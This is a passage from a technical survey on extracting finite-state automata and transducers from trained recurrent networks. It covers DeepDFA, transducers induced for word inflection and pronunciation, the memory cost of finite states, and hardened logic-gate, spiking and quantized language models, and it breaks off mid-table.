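The training task itself rewards this. Suppose that every row in the parity network gives probability $p$ to the correct next state. After $n$ symbols, the probability of being in the correct state is

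$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^n}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.98$ this is only 0.65 after 30 symbols, and most of the training strings are no longer than that. With $p = 0.999$ it is 0.97. Small uncertainties compound over a long string, so the network can lower its error by making each row nearly one-hot.

In the final step, which is a larger change, Umili and Capobianco read the DFA at the minimum temperature, in practice by selecting the largest entry in each row. They observed that the soft and hardened networks have the same accuracy once the temperature reaches about 0.8.

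The soft and hardened networks can still disagree on particular strings. Suppose a network starts in an accepting state and, on the symbol a, stays there with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves to a dead state. It accepts "a" with probability 0.6 and "aa" with probability 0.36. With a cutoff of one half, the soft network accepts "a" and rejects "aa", while the hardened one accepts both. Umili and Capobianco write that there is no difference between the trained model and the automaton. This is exactly true of the hardened network, which meets all three conditions for exact extraction, but only approximately true of the network at 0.82.

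### DeepDFA against other learners

On the Tomita languages, DeepDFA found a DFA of the correct size with 100% test accuracy in all five runs for every language. The training strings had up to 30 symbols and the test strings had 90. With ten states, DeepDFA used 220 weights, while the ordinary LSTMs and GRUs it was compared with used between 3,030 and 62,000.

Umili and Capobianco applied the extraction method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav to those ordinary networks. The method matched DeepDFA on every language except Tomita 6, where its automata averaged 171 states instead of three. DFA-inductor, a SAT-based learner, was also perfect on all seven languages. DFA-generator, an earlier network structured like an automaton but with no step to make its values discrete, was less reliable and much slower.

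Random DFAs with 10 to 30 states gave a harder test:

| Target: states, symbols | DeepDFA: accuracy, states found | Ordinary network with extraction | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 100%, 8.0 | 99.9%, 16 | 100%, 7.8 |
| 10, 3 | 100%, 10.6 | 97.4%, 296 | 100%, 10 |
| 20, 2 | 100%, 14.0 | 99.9%, 197 | 100%, 14 |
| 20, 3 | 99.9%, 18.7 | 69.5%, 390 | 100%, 18.4 |
| 30, 2 | 100%, 22.6 | 99.9%, 77 | out of memory |
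| 30, 3 | 100%, 28.0 | 61.7%, 373 | out of memory |

The targets often minimize to fewer states than their nominal size, so a result of 14 states for a target with a nominal 20 is not an error. DeepDFA took about a minute on targets with up to 20 states and about 15 minutes on those with 30. The SAT solver took 42 seconds to 14 minutes on the targets it could solve.

For DeepDFA and the ordinary networks, these figures average only the best five of ten runs, so they show what a user could get by training several times and selecting well, not what one run is likely to give. The scores for ordinary networks measure the DFAs extracted from them, so a low score could be due to either the network or the extraction.

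DeepDFA also needs more states than the target automaton has. For a target with 20 states and three symbols, it worked best when the network had at least 70 states. Accuracy stayed high with up to 120 states, the largest number tested, and the automata it found stayed close to the correct size.

### Wrong labels and uncertain symbols

Gradient training has its clearest advantage over the SAT solver when some labels are wrong. DFA-inductor looks for a DFA that agrees with every label, so it needs extra states to reproduce the wrong ones. When Umili and Capobianco flipped 1% of the labels, it returned a 12-state DFA for Tomita 1, which needs two states, and ran out of memory on Tomita 3 to 7. DeepDFA still recovered all seven languages perfectly, and on Tomita 5 it tolerated up to 15% wrong labels. The comparison did not include a solver that could ignore some labels, which might have done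 better than DFA-inductor.

On the random DFAs with 1% wrong labels, DeepDFA's average accuracy was between 93.6% and 99.6%, and the SAT solver solved none of them. With three input symbols, DeepDFA's automata were much larger than in the earlier table, at 37, 35 and 55 states. Some of the change may come from the averaging, because the noisy results include all ten runs. On the smallest target, extraction from an ordinary network was more accurate than DeepDFA, at 98.4% compared with 93.6%.

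DeepDFA can also read uncertain symbols. If the input is a list of probabilities $x_{t,p}$, one for each symbol $p$, the update becomes a weighted average over the matrices:

$$h_t = \sum_p x_{t,p}\; h_{t-1}\,T[p].$$

When Umili and Capobianco added random noise to the input symbols, this version lost accuracy more gradually than the SAT solver, which had to round each input to the nearest symbol first.

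### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several successors use this update with an automaton that is already known. A second paper named *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) fixes the matrices to match a given rule and trains a separate network to recognize the symbols in images. In one navigation task, an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door without touching lava. The agent knows the rule but has to learn what each object looks like. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) also converts a known DFA into a DeepDFA layer. Extraction is unnecessary in these systems because the automaton is an input.

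In *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, Dhayalkar (2025) uses the same multiplication by one matrix per symbol. The goal is a probabilistic automaton, so the matrix entries can stay between 0 and 1, and the training labels are acceptance probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Dhayalkar reports that the trained networks reproduce the original automata's behavior exactly.

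*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends this approach to learning complete algorithms. At each step, a small network reads one cell of a grid that can grow without limit, writes a symbol and moves. Each symbol again has its own matrix, which multiplies the hidden state to update it. In the Softmax version, the matrix entries are probabilities. The training data include every symbol an expert program writes and every move it makes, but not the program's internal states.

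Their networks learned to add 5,000-digit binary numbers, the longest tested, from 25 examples with at most three digits. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 examples to simulate any Turing machine. It passed tests on inputs of up to 500 symbols, including tests on five machines that were not in its training examples.

For the Softmax version, Papazov and colleagues select the largest transition probabilities, as in DeepDFA, and prove that the resulting controllers correctly perform binary arithmetic and simulate Turing machines on inputs of any length, which tests on long strings cannot establish. The proofs for the neural controllers themselves need extra assumptions, which the researchers support with experiments, so the gap between soft and hardened networks remains.

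Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also generalized to extremely long numbers in binary arithmetic when given the same kind of training. The detailed examples may therefore matter more for generalization than the automaton-shaped design. The design adds a simple way to read out the controller.

### Interpreted network or fitted automaton

DeepDFA is arguably just an automaton fitted by gradient descent. Each weight scores a transition or acceptance in some state, so there is no other computation to interpret. If so, its natural competitors are SAT solvers and state-merging algorithms, and the main question is which method finds the right automaton most efficiently. Aichernig and colleagues take a similar view of their own method, writing that their network is meant to help infer an automaton, not to predict outputs for new inputs.

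DeepDFA is arguably a network because of how it learns and what it can connect to. It tolerates wrong labels, benefits from spare states, and passes gradients to other networks, as in the systems that learn to recognize symbols in images. Before hardening, it can also behave in ways that the automaton read from its weights does not. The cell of Aichernig and colleagues is arguably a network for a different reason, since an intermediate layer of 256 units computes each transition. The extracted table lists that layer's result for every recorded state and symbol but does not show how its weights produce the result.

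The difference between recovering a language and studying a trained network matters most when a method returns a large automaton. Umili and Capobianco count the 171 states extracted for Tomita 6 as an overestimate, which is correct if the goal is to recover the language. But the extended version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* describes cases where a large extracted DFA reveals that an apparently perfect network has not learned the simple rule behind its training data. The large automaton is then useful evidence about that network. DeepDFA's three-state automaton describes the language better but provides no information about the ordinary network.

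## Word inflection and spelling: transducers from a network trained for extraction

Most of the networks described so far learned artificial languages whose smallest automaton the researchers already knew. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) trained recurrent networks on real words to inflect them, predict their pronunciations and modernize historical spellings. They then built a finite-state transducer for each task from the network's hidden states. Phone keyboards and small embedded devices use transducers because they are faster and need less computing power than neural networks.

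The researchers trained the network only to extract a transducer from it, so they changed the training to make extraction easier. But the network's hidden states remain continuous, and the extraction relies on clustering after training.

### Automata that write

A finite-state transducer writes output on its transitions, like a Mealy machine, but a single transition can write several symbols or none, and can also read nothing. This transducer turns "cat" into "cats":

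| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | c | 1 |
| 1 | a | a | 2 |
| 2 | t | t | 3 |
| 3 | nothing | s | 4 |

The last transition reads nothing, which can make a larger machine nondeterministic. If state 3 also had a transition for another letter, the machine could either read that letter or write the s first. Ginn and colleagues avoid this by attaching the extra output to a neighboring letter, so that the machine reads t and writes "ts". Each combination of state and input symbol can then have a single next state and a single output.

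A transducer is also an ordinary automaton whose symbols are pairs, such as c:c and t:ts, so methods for extracting and minimizing DFAs need few changes. A network produces some output for any word, but a transducer produces none if it lacks a transition the word requires.

### From word pairs to a transducer

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Align** each input with its output, so that every input symbol has a piece of output, which may be empty.
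2. **Train** a one-layer Elman network to predict each piece of output.
3. **Record** the network's hidden states on the training words and on artificial words.
4. **Cluster** these states with k-means, using at least 50 clusters.
5. **Split** clusters that have conflicting transitions.
6. **Minimize** the resulting transducer.

The alignment algorithm favors pairs of symbols that often occur together across the whole dataset. A simpler method, which aligns each pair of words separately with the fewest edits, worked about as well when input and output shared an alphabet. On Georgian pronunciation, where the alphabets differ, the simpler method lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 40.7%.

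The network's equations follow the structure of a transducer:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = \text{softmax}\big(W_y\,[h_t, x_{t+1}]\big).$$

The brackets join two vectors into one. The prediction depends on the current state and the next input symbol, as a transducer's output does. Training therefore gives the network a correct answer at every position.

The artificial words in step 3 reveal transitions that the training words do not use. For inflection, the researchers combine known words with new grammatical tags, such as "plural" or "past tense". For the other tasks, they generate strings of up to six symbols from short letter sequences in the training data. Leaving these words out lowered accuracy on Georgian pronunciation by 8 points but made little difference to Swedish spelling.

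The algorithm uses a threshold to decide when to split a cluster. Suppose the network reads the letter t from 40 hidden states in one cluster, and 25 of them move to cluster A, 14 to B and one to C. With a threshold of 3, the algorithm trains a simple classifier to separate the states that lead to A from those that lead to B, and makes each group a separate state. It discards the transition to C. A split can create new conflicts in the states that lead to the old cluster, so the algorithm rechecks those states.

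Ginn and colleagues tuned the procedure separately for each dataset, with up to 50 training runs for the network and 100 runs of the extraction. The networks had only 16 to 128 hidden units, so even the largest datasets took about a day on one graphics processor.

### What a small spectral norm does

The training loss includes a penalty on the spectral norm of the weight matrices that update the hidden state. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, explain why it matters for a tanh network. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so for any two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ that receive the same input,

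$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x)\| \le \|W_h\|\,\|h - h'\|.$$

If the norm is below 1, every step brings the two states closer together. Ginn and colleagues expected this to make the network behave more like a finite-state machine. Noise during training has a similar effect, but only indirectly.

With one hidden unit, the matrix is a single number $w$, and its norm is $|w|$. The next table shows five applications of the update $h \to \tanh(wh)$ from each of three starting states.

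| Starting state | After five steps, w = 0.5 | After five steps, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.957 |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.957 |
| −0.9 | −0.026 | −0.957 |

With $w = 0.5$, the states 0.9 and 0.7 converge, as extraction requires. But −0.9 converges with them, so the unit soon loses the distinction between positive and negative states. With $w = 2$, the two positive states still converge because the tanh flattens out, but −0.9 stays far from them, so the unit can store one bit indefinitely. However, states near zero move apart before they settle, so 0.01 and −0.01 end up on opposite sides.

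A norm below 1 therefore rules out permanent memory. If the same symbol repeats indefinitely, all hidden states approach a single point. But a network that computes parity must keep "even" and "odd" apart through any number of 0s.

Miller and Hardt also calculate how quickly such a network forgets. Let $\lambda < 1$ be the factor by which each step shrinks differences, and let $C$ limit how far one input can move the state. A network that had read only the last $k$ symbols would be within $\varepsilon$ of the real hidden state if

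$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(C/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the number of symbols needed rises from eight at $\lambda = 0.5$ to 66 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Words are short, so a norm slightly below 1 could leave enough memory for inflection, while a much smaller one could not. The grammatical tags come before the word, so the network has to retain them until it reaches the ending.

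Ginn and colleagues add the penalty with a fixed weight of 0.1 and set no upper limit on the norm, so a network can keep a norm above 1 if the extra memory improves its predictions enough. They do not report the norms of their trained networks, so it is unknown whether any network met the condition for guaranteed convergence.

### Accuracy on inflection

The inflection datasets come from a 2020 competition. The expert standard is a set of transducers that 19 students with some training in linguistics or computer science wrote by hand. *Linguist vs. Machine* (Beemer, Boston and colleagues, 2020) describes these transducers.

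The automatic baselines are OSTIA, a state-merging algorithm from 1993, and a later version that considers states in a different order. OSTIA moves each output as early as possible and merges states unless doing so would contradict a training example. It reproduces the training data perfectly, but it can merge two unrelated states when no example distinguishes them.

The table shows the percentage of test words for which each transducer gave exactly the right form. The third column gives the better of the two OSTIA results.

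| Language | Expert | OSTIA | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewa | 100.0 | 61.8 | 99.3 |
| Akan | 100.0 | 61.5 | 97.5 |
| Cebuano | 86.5 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| Zarma | 100.0 | 43.8 | 75.0 |
| O'odham | 71.0 | 1.3 | 57.0 |
| Swahili | 100.0 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| Maori | 66.7 | 4.8 | 45.2 |
| Ingrian | 92.9 | 0.9 | 43.8 |
| Tagalog | 77.8 | 1.9 | 38.3 |
| Average of 22 languages | 90 | 19 | 76 |

The extracted transducers beat both versions of OSTIA on every language except Swahili. On nine of the 22 languages, they came within five points of the expert transducers. The list of datasets also includes Sanskrit and Mezquital Otomi, which have by far the largest training sets, about 23,000 examples each, but the results omit both without explanation.

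Beemer and colleagues explain why some of these languages are difficult. Ingrian has many inflectional classes and complicated consonant changes. In Maori, the passive ending can't be predicted from the active form. For example, *neke* becomes *nekehia*, but *nehu* becomes *nehua*. Tagalog often repeats the beginning of a word, as when *sulat* becomes *susulat*. A transducer can do this only if it has a separate state for each consonant it may need to repeat.

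OSTIA is a weak baseline for this task. The students' paper also includes an automatic, non-neural method that learns how known forms of a word relate to each other and predicts the missing form by a vote among the resulting rules. It beat the extracted transducers on 16 of the 20 languages where both have scores, tied on one and lost on three. It scored 100% on Swahili and 77.2% on Ingrian. It isn't a direct substitute for extraction, because it is specific to inflection and doesn't produce a single transducer, but its results show that the training data supported much higher accuracy than extraction achieved.

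### Pronunciation and historical spelling

The extracted transducers did less well on the other two tasks. On pronunciation, they beat both versions of OSTIA in all 15 languages but averaged only 33% accuracy, compared with 6% and 9% for the OSTIA versions. On historical spelling, they averaged 51% over seven languages, compared with 44% for OSTIA and 37% for leaving every word unchanged. OSTIA beat them on German, Portuguese and Icelandic, even though some of its runs reached a one-day time limit before it had finished merging states.

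Gorman, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Multilingual Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion*, provide a better standard of comparison for pronunciation. On the same 15 languages, they tested other models, including a weighted finite-state model that scores each possible pronunciation of the whole word and picks the best one. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy.

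| Language | Extracted transducer | Weighted finite-state model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 59.6% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Hungarian | 52.2% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Vietnamese | 23.3% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| French | 20.0% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Korean | 5.7% | 47.8% | 53.1% |
| Average of 15 languages | 33% | 78% | 83% |

The weighted model is also finite-state, so having finitely many states can't be the main reason for the low scores of the extracted transducers.

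### Letters that depend on what follows

Ginn and colleagues attribute much of the problem to outputs that depend on later letters. For example, the letter c stands for a k sound in "cat" and an s sound in "cent". The network has to output the sound when it reads the c, before it reads the next letter. The hidden state at that point can't contain the missing information, so neither more training nor better clustering would help.

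One remedy is to delay the output. The transducer could write nothing for c, then write "k" and the vowel if the next letter is a, or "s" and the vowel if it is e. This requires a different alignment. Another remedy is to read the word in both directions and use the two resulting states to choose each output. This is called a bimachine, and a standard construction converts it into a transducer. Ginn and colleagues propose both remedies but do not test them.

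The alignment can also fail when a word has as many letters as phonetic symbols. In "rite", the letter i stands for a diphthong, which the dataset writes as two symbols, and the final e is silent. The algorithm pairs each letter with one symbol, so it pairs t with the second half of the diphthong and e with the final consonant.

Inflection is less affected because the tags come first and already determine much of the ending. But right-hand context may matter there too. The paper's list of input symbols has no end-of-word marker. A transducer that forms plurals by attaching the s to the last letter must write "rs" for the r in "car" but only "r" for the r in "card", and it can't distinguish the two words at that point because the input so far is the same.

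### 280 states for Cebuano

On Cebuano, the extracted and expert transducers each get 96 of 111 test words correct. The expert transducer has 30 states, while the extracted one has 280 even after minimization. The training set contains only 420 examples, so the extracted transducer has about two states for every three examples.

This weakens the case for extraction as a way to get a readable machine. A single wrong or missing transition can stop minimization from merging two states that should be one. Ginn and colleagues suggest that an expert could correct an extracted transducer with small edits, which would take less time than writing one. This is plausible for isolated errors, but finding the right place for an edit is harder among 280 states than among 30. They did not test how long the corrections would take.

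The expected time saving is also uncertain. According to the paper, writing a transducer by hand takes about 40 hours. Beemer and colleagues estimated a total of 627 working hours from earlier course surveys, rather than recording them, and divided it among the 13 to 15 languages that they considered nearly complete. Some very regular languages took only 30 minutes. The students submitted a grammar only if it came within 5% of the competition's neural baselines on development data, so the comparison leaves out languages that were too difficult to describe by hand in five weeks.

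### Two missing measurements

Ginn and colleagues do not say in the main text or the appendices how accurate the networks were from which they extracted the transducers. Without this figure, readers cannot tell whether an error on a test word came from the network or from the extraction.

Results from other networks are only a rough substitute. In *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020), the competition that supplied the inflection data, the best neural system scored 82.5% on O'odham, compared with 57.0% for the extracted transducer. Many systems scored 100% on Zarma, compared with 75.0% for the transducer, though the Zarma test has only 16 words. Most of those systems were larger and used more powerful designs, so a one-layer Elman network might have scored well below them.

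The paper also reports no comparison with networks trained without the spectral penalty. Ginn and colleagues write that they found the penalty made extraction more robust, but they give no figures, and all the reported networks use a penalty weight of 0.1.

They did test their other main change to training, which was to have the network predict each output symbol. They compared this with predicting the next pair of input and output symbols, and with classifying whole strings of pairs as correct or incorrect.

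| Dataset | Output symbol | Next pair | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapotecan inflection | 66.6% | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| Kongo inflection | 84.6% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Georgian pronunciation | 59.6% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| Swedish spelling | 53.9% | 57.9% | 54.9% |

No objective was consistently best, and the researchers conclude that the procedure is robust to this choice. The main results list 57.9% for Swedish, which matches the next-pair network in this comparison, not the standard one. There is little evidence that training for extraction improved the transducers, because one change had no consistent benefit and no test of the other has been published.

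### The condition that remains unmet

The Elman network here meets two of the three conditions for exact extraction, because it carries only $h_t$ from one step to the next and its update is deterministic after training. Ginn and colleagues chose this design partly because they consider gated networks unsuitable, arguing that the memory cells retain information about earlier states. This objection applies to LSTMs but not to GRUs, which have no separate memory cell.

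The network does not meet the condition of visiting only finitely many states, and a small spectral norm would not change this. For example, a single linear unit with the update $h \to 0.5h + 0.5$ on some symbol has norm 0.5, so the difference between two states halves each time the unit reads that symbol. If the unit starts at 0 and keeps reading the symbol, its state becomes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with values that get closer together but never repeat.

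Clusters can therefore still have conflicting transitions, and splitting resolves only those that appear often enough in the recorded data. The transducer also differs from the network by design, because its transitions for the training words use the correct outputs from the data, even where the network predicts something else. Ginn and colleagues do not measure how often the transducer and the network agree.

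Strictly limiting the norm would be another way to get an exact transducer. By Miller and Hardt's bound, the last $k$ symbols would then determine the hidden state to within $\varepsilon$. If the network's highest-scoring output always led the others by too much for an error of that size to change the order, a transducer that stored the last $k$ symbols would match the network on every string. But with 26 letters and $k = 8$ there are about 209 billion such sequences, so this would be practical only if most of them could share states.

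## What a finite state costs in memory and accuracy

A network with $k$ possible hidden states can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information from one step to the next. A network with $n$ binary units has at most $2^n$ states, so it can carry at most $n$ bits. Some tasks require more memory than this, however well the network is trained. Discrete states can also lower accuracy on tasks well within the limit, because they make training harder and because hardening a soft network changes what it computes.

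### How many states a task needs

The table gives the size of the smallest automaton for five tasks.

| Task | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 1 |
| One kind of bracket, nested up to 10 deep | 12 | 3.6 |
| Two kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep | 2,048 | 11 |
| Majority, up to 35 symbols | 36 | 5.2 |
| Holding ten symbols from an alphabet of eight | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |

With one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of $D$, the automaton needs $D + 1$ states to count from 0 to $D$ and a dead state for strings that break the rules, for a total of $D + 2$. With two kinds, its state must record the type of every open bracket. There are $2^{D+1} - 1$ possible sequences of up to $D$ open brackets, and the dead state brings the total to $2^{D+1}$.

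For majority, the lead of 1s over 0s has $2l + 1$ possible values in strings of up to $l$ symbols. But the remaining symbols can't overturn a lead larger than about $l/2$, so the counter can stop there, which leaves $l + 1$ states.

Copying requires many more states. Once the network has read all ten symbols, each of the $8^{10}$ possible strings must have its own state, since each requires a different output. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves more generally that a model with $|S|$ states that copies random strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols has an error rate above $1 - |S|/D^L$. A network with 50 centroids could therefore copy at most 50 of the billion strings correctly, and one with 20 binary units at most one in 1,024. Stacking layers helps only by adding their bits. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a similar bound on the sum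 of the logarithms of the layers' state counts.

Real-valued networks also have limited memory in practice. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) found that several types of recurrent network could remember about as many random inputs as they had hidden units.

A few states are sometimes enough even when the input is complicated. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, trained simulated robots to imitate an expert. In one task, a display shows the robot one of 512 values, but the expert's later actions depend only on which quarter of the range the value is in. The robot therefore needs only four states, or two bits of memory, and the trained networks used close to two bits.

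Storing information outside the network also reduces the number of states it needs. The controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained to add 5,000-digit numbers could have few states because the digits stayed on the grid. Even the expert program that simulates any Turing machine has only 15 states.

### One unit per state or a binary vector

A network that gives each state its own centroid or unit grows in proportion to the number of states $k$ or faster, while a binary vector grows with $\log_2 k$. The table compares three designs: centroids with 100 coordinates each, DeepDFA's transition matrix for one input symbol, and the weight matrix for one symbol in Zeng and colleagues' binary network.

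| Bits | States | Centroid parameters | DeepDFA weights per symbol | Binary network's weights per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | about 1 million | 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 105 million | 1.1 trillion | 400 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 107 billion | about $10^{18}$ | 900 |

The last column gives a minimum, because a network may need more units to compute its transitions than to store its state. Parity needs one bit of state, for example, but its threshold network had two units.

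Binary vectors also let the network reuse what it learns. In the copying task, three binary units can hold one symbol, so 30 units can hold all ten, with a few more to track the position. The same weights preserve the first symbol whatever the other nine are. In DeepDFA, each combination of symbols is a state with its own row of weights, and training has to learn every row separately.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) gives the example of 100,000 types of bracket nested up to three deep. There are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of open brackets, so a design with one unit per state would need about that many units. An earlier construction would need about $10^{20}$. The paper proves that the number of units can instead grow in proportion to the depth times the logarithm of the number of bracket types, which is about 50 here before multiplying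 by a constant factor. No design with finite-precision units can use fewer units by more than a constant factor.

This efficiency makes the extracted automaton too large to read. A 30-bit state for copying gives an automaton with about a billion states and 8.6 billion transitions while it holds the string. Enumerating them would take less than three hours at a million updates per second, but minimization couldn't shrink the result, because no two of the states are equivalent. A person could understand such a network only by describing its units separately, for example as ten slots that each store a symbol.

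Hidden Markov models show how well models that occupy one state at a time perform on real text. They move at random between $k$ states, each with its own probabilities for the next word. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) reported a perplexity of 125.0 for a very large model, compared with 284.6 for an earlier model with 900 states. Adding states continued to help up to 65,536 states, or 16 bits of memory, but with diminishing returns. Among the models compared in *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022), the best hidden Markov model had a test perplexity of 116.0, while the best model of any kind had 57.3.

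*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compared a 16,384-state hidden Markov model, whose structured matrices save computation, with an ordinary 1,024-state one. The two used similar amounts of computation, and the larger model was not significantly better. These results probably overstate what a single discrete state could achieve, because a hidden Markov model carries a vector of probabilities, as DeepDFA does before hardening, and averages its predictions over all the states it might be in.

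### Failed training runs within the capacity limit

Even a network with enough states may not learn to use them correctly. Li and colleagues measured this with a network whose only memory is a discrete code. At each step, the network computes a vector, replaces it with the nearest of $K$ learned codes, and passes only that code to the next step. They trained the network with the straight-through estimator and tested it on a task that requires eight states, with 24 runs for each value of $K$.

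| Available codes | Successful runs out of 24 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 |
| 24 | 23 |

Eight codes are enough in principle, but the network learned the task reliably only with three times as many. DeepDFA also worked best with spare states, at least 70 for a 20-state target.

Long delays were also an obstacle. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 runs that had to store two or three bits succeeded. The training signal appears to be an important part of the problem. In a robot task with camera images, one of 16 ordinary runs learned to store the necessary information. When the network also had to predict the expert's future actions during training, 13 of 16 runs learned to store it, with no increase in capacity.

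Some of this difficulty may come from using small networks. On another memory test, a GRU with 128 units was more reliable than the discrete network, but small networks with continuous states also failed. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of discrete states.

The straight-through estimator's biased gradient probably causes some of the trouble. *End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (2025) proves for a one-dimensional example that, far from a threshold, this bias can be nearly as large as the slope of the loss. Soft states avoid this bias but have almost no gradient once they harden.

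The cost can be much smaller on easy languages, where binary units took 30% more epochs to train.

### Translation with recurrent logic gates

*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much performance a network loses on a language task when it is hardened. The network consists of two-input logic gates, such as AND and OR, of which there are 16 possible types. During training, every unit computes a softmax-weighted average of all 16. The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so AND becomes $xy$ and OR becomes $x + y - xy$. The network is hardened after training, when each unit keeps only its most probable gate and all values become 0 or 1.

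The researchers trained the network to translate from English to German on 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a limit of 16 words per sentence. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network | BLEU | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 5.98 | 35.3% |
| GRU | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Logic gates, soft | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 4.59 | 29.6% |
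| Logic gates, hardened | 4.39 | 27.7% |

The hardened network scores 1.02 BLEU below the GRU. The soft network is already 0.41 below, and hardening lowers the score by another 0.61. The logic network scores above the ordinary recurrent network before hardening, but below it afterward. However, all five models translate poorly, and the final comparison doesn't include how much the scores vary between runs. In shorter training runs of a similar logic network, the standard deviation was 0.33 BLEU.

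Limited capacity can't explain the loss. The encoder's state has 32,000 binary units, more than 100 times the number needed to store a 16-word sentence from the 16,000-word vocabulary, which contains at most 223 bits. In a separate test of reproducing words read 12 steps earlier, the logic network was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the GRU. Bührer and colleagues don't specify whether the logic network was hardened for this test.

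Optimization probably contributes. The researchers list vanishing gradients on long sequences as a weakness, although they measured healthy gradients in every layer at the end of training with the 16-word limit. In short trials with a limit of 64 words, accuracy averaged 7.6% with a standard deviation of 13.1 points, which suggests that some runs failed almost completely.

The hardened encoder has finitely many states and updates deterministically. Bührer and colleagues start it from random noise, but if it started from a fixed binary state, exact extraction would be possible in principle. Even then, its 32,000 binary units allow about $10^{9633}$ states, so the only practical description of the network is the circuit itself.

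### Why hardening changes the answer

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes two ways in which hardening changes a gate network. The first is selecting a single gate for each unit. If a unit gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4, its soft output on inputs 1 and 0 is 0.4, but after hardening it becomes a pure AND gate and outputs 0. The second is rounding the inputs. A pure AND gate with two inputs of 0.6 outputs 0.36 during training, but it outputs 1 if both inputs round to 1.

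Choosing the most probable gate for each unit also doesn't necessarily produce the best discrete network. Suppose a signal should pass through two units unchanged, and each unit can either copy or invert it. This works if both units copy or both invert. But if copying is slightly more probable in the first unit and inverting is slightly more probable in the second, choosing the most probable gate for each inverts the signal every time, even though changing either gate would fix the error.

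Hardening the logic gates in an image classifier can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports a final difference of less than 0.1 percentage points, and *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) found a substantial drop early in training but a very small one later. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduced the drop by adding Gumbel noise and selecting a single gate during training.

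The translation network lost 3.2 points, possibly because a recurrent network uses the same gates repeatedly, so a wrong bit at one step can affect all later steps. The experiment can't confirm this, because hardening also rounded the word embeddings and the task was different. Aichernig and colleagues avoided a drop on their training data by stopping training only when the hardened network was correct.

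### Language models with binary signals

Spiking language models, whose units send only 0s and 1s and are trained with a surrogate gradient, allow comparisons on larger text datasets. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) compares a spiking version of RWKV, a recurrent language model, with an ordinary version trained on the same data. The comparison uses the best model size for each training budget. Loss is in nats, and an increase of $x$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^x$.

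| Training operations | Ordinary RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| $10^{18}$ | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

Spiking raised perplexity by 40% at the smallest compute budget, and the increase shrank steadily to 25% at the largest. Even with $10^{19}$ operations, the spiking model did slightly worse than the ordinary one did with $3 \times 10^{18}$. Saunders and colleagues didn't compare the two versions at larger budgets.

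These models don't have finite states in the sense that extraction requires. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) gives the standard equation for a spiking unit:

$$U_t = I_t + \beta U_{t-1} - S_{t-1}U_{\text{thr}}.$$

The spike $S_t$ is 1 if the potential $U_t$ reaches the threshold $U_{\text{thr}}$ and 0 otherwise. A ternary version of the model allows three spike values. But the potential is a real number that passes to the next step, much as an LSTM's cell state does. The results of Saunders and colleagues therefore measure how much binary signals reduce performance, which may be less than a binary state would.

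### Language models with rounded states

Other researchers round the state itself, usually after training and to save memory. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) tested three large models that combine recurrent and attention layers. They rounded the recurrent state after every token but kept the weights at full precision. The table gives the median increase in loss per token, in nats, when the state is rounded to the nearest value.

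| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
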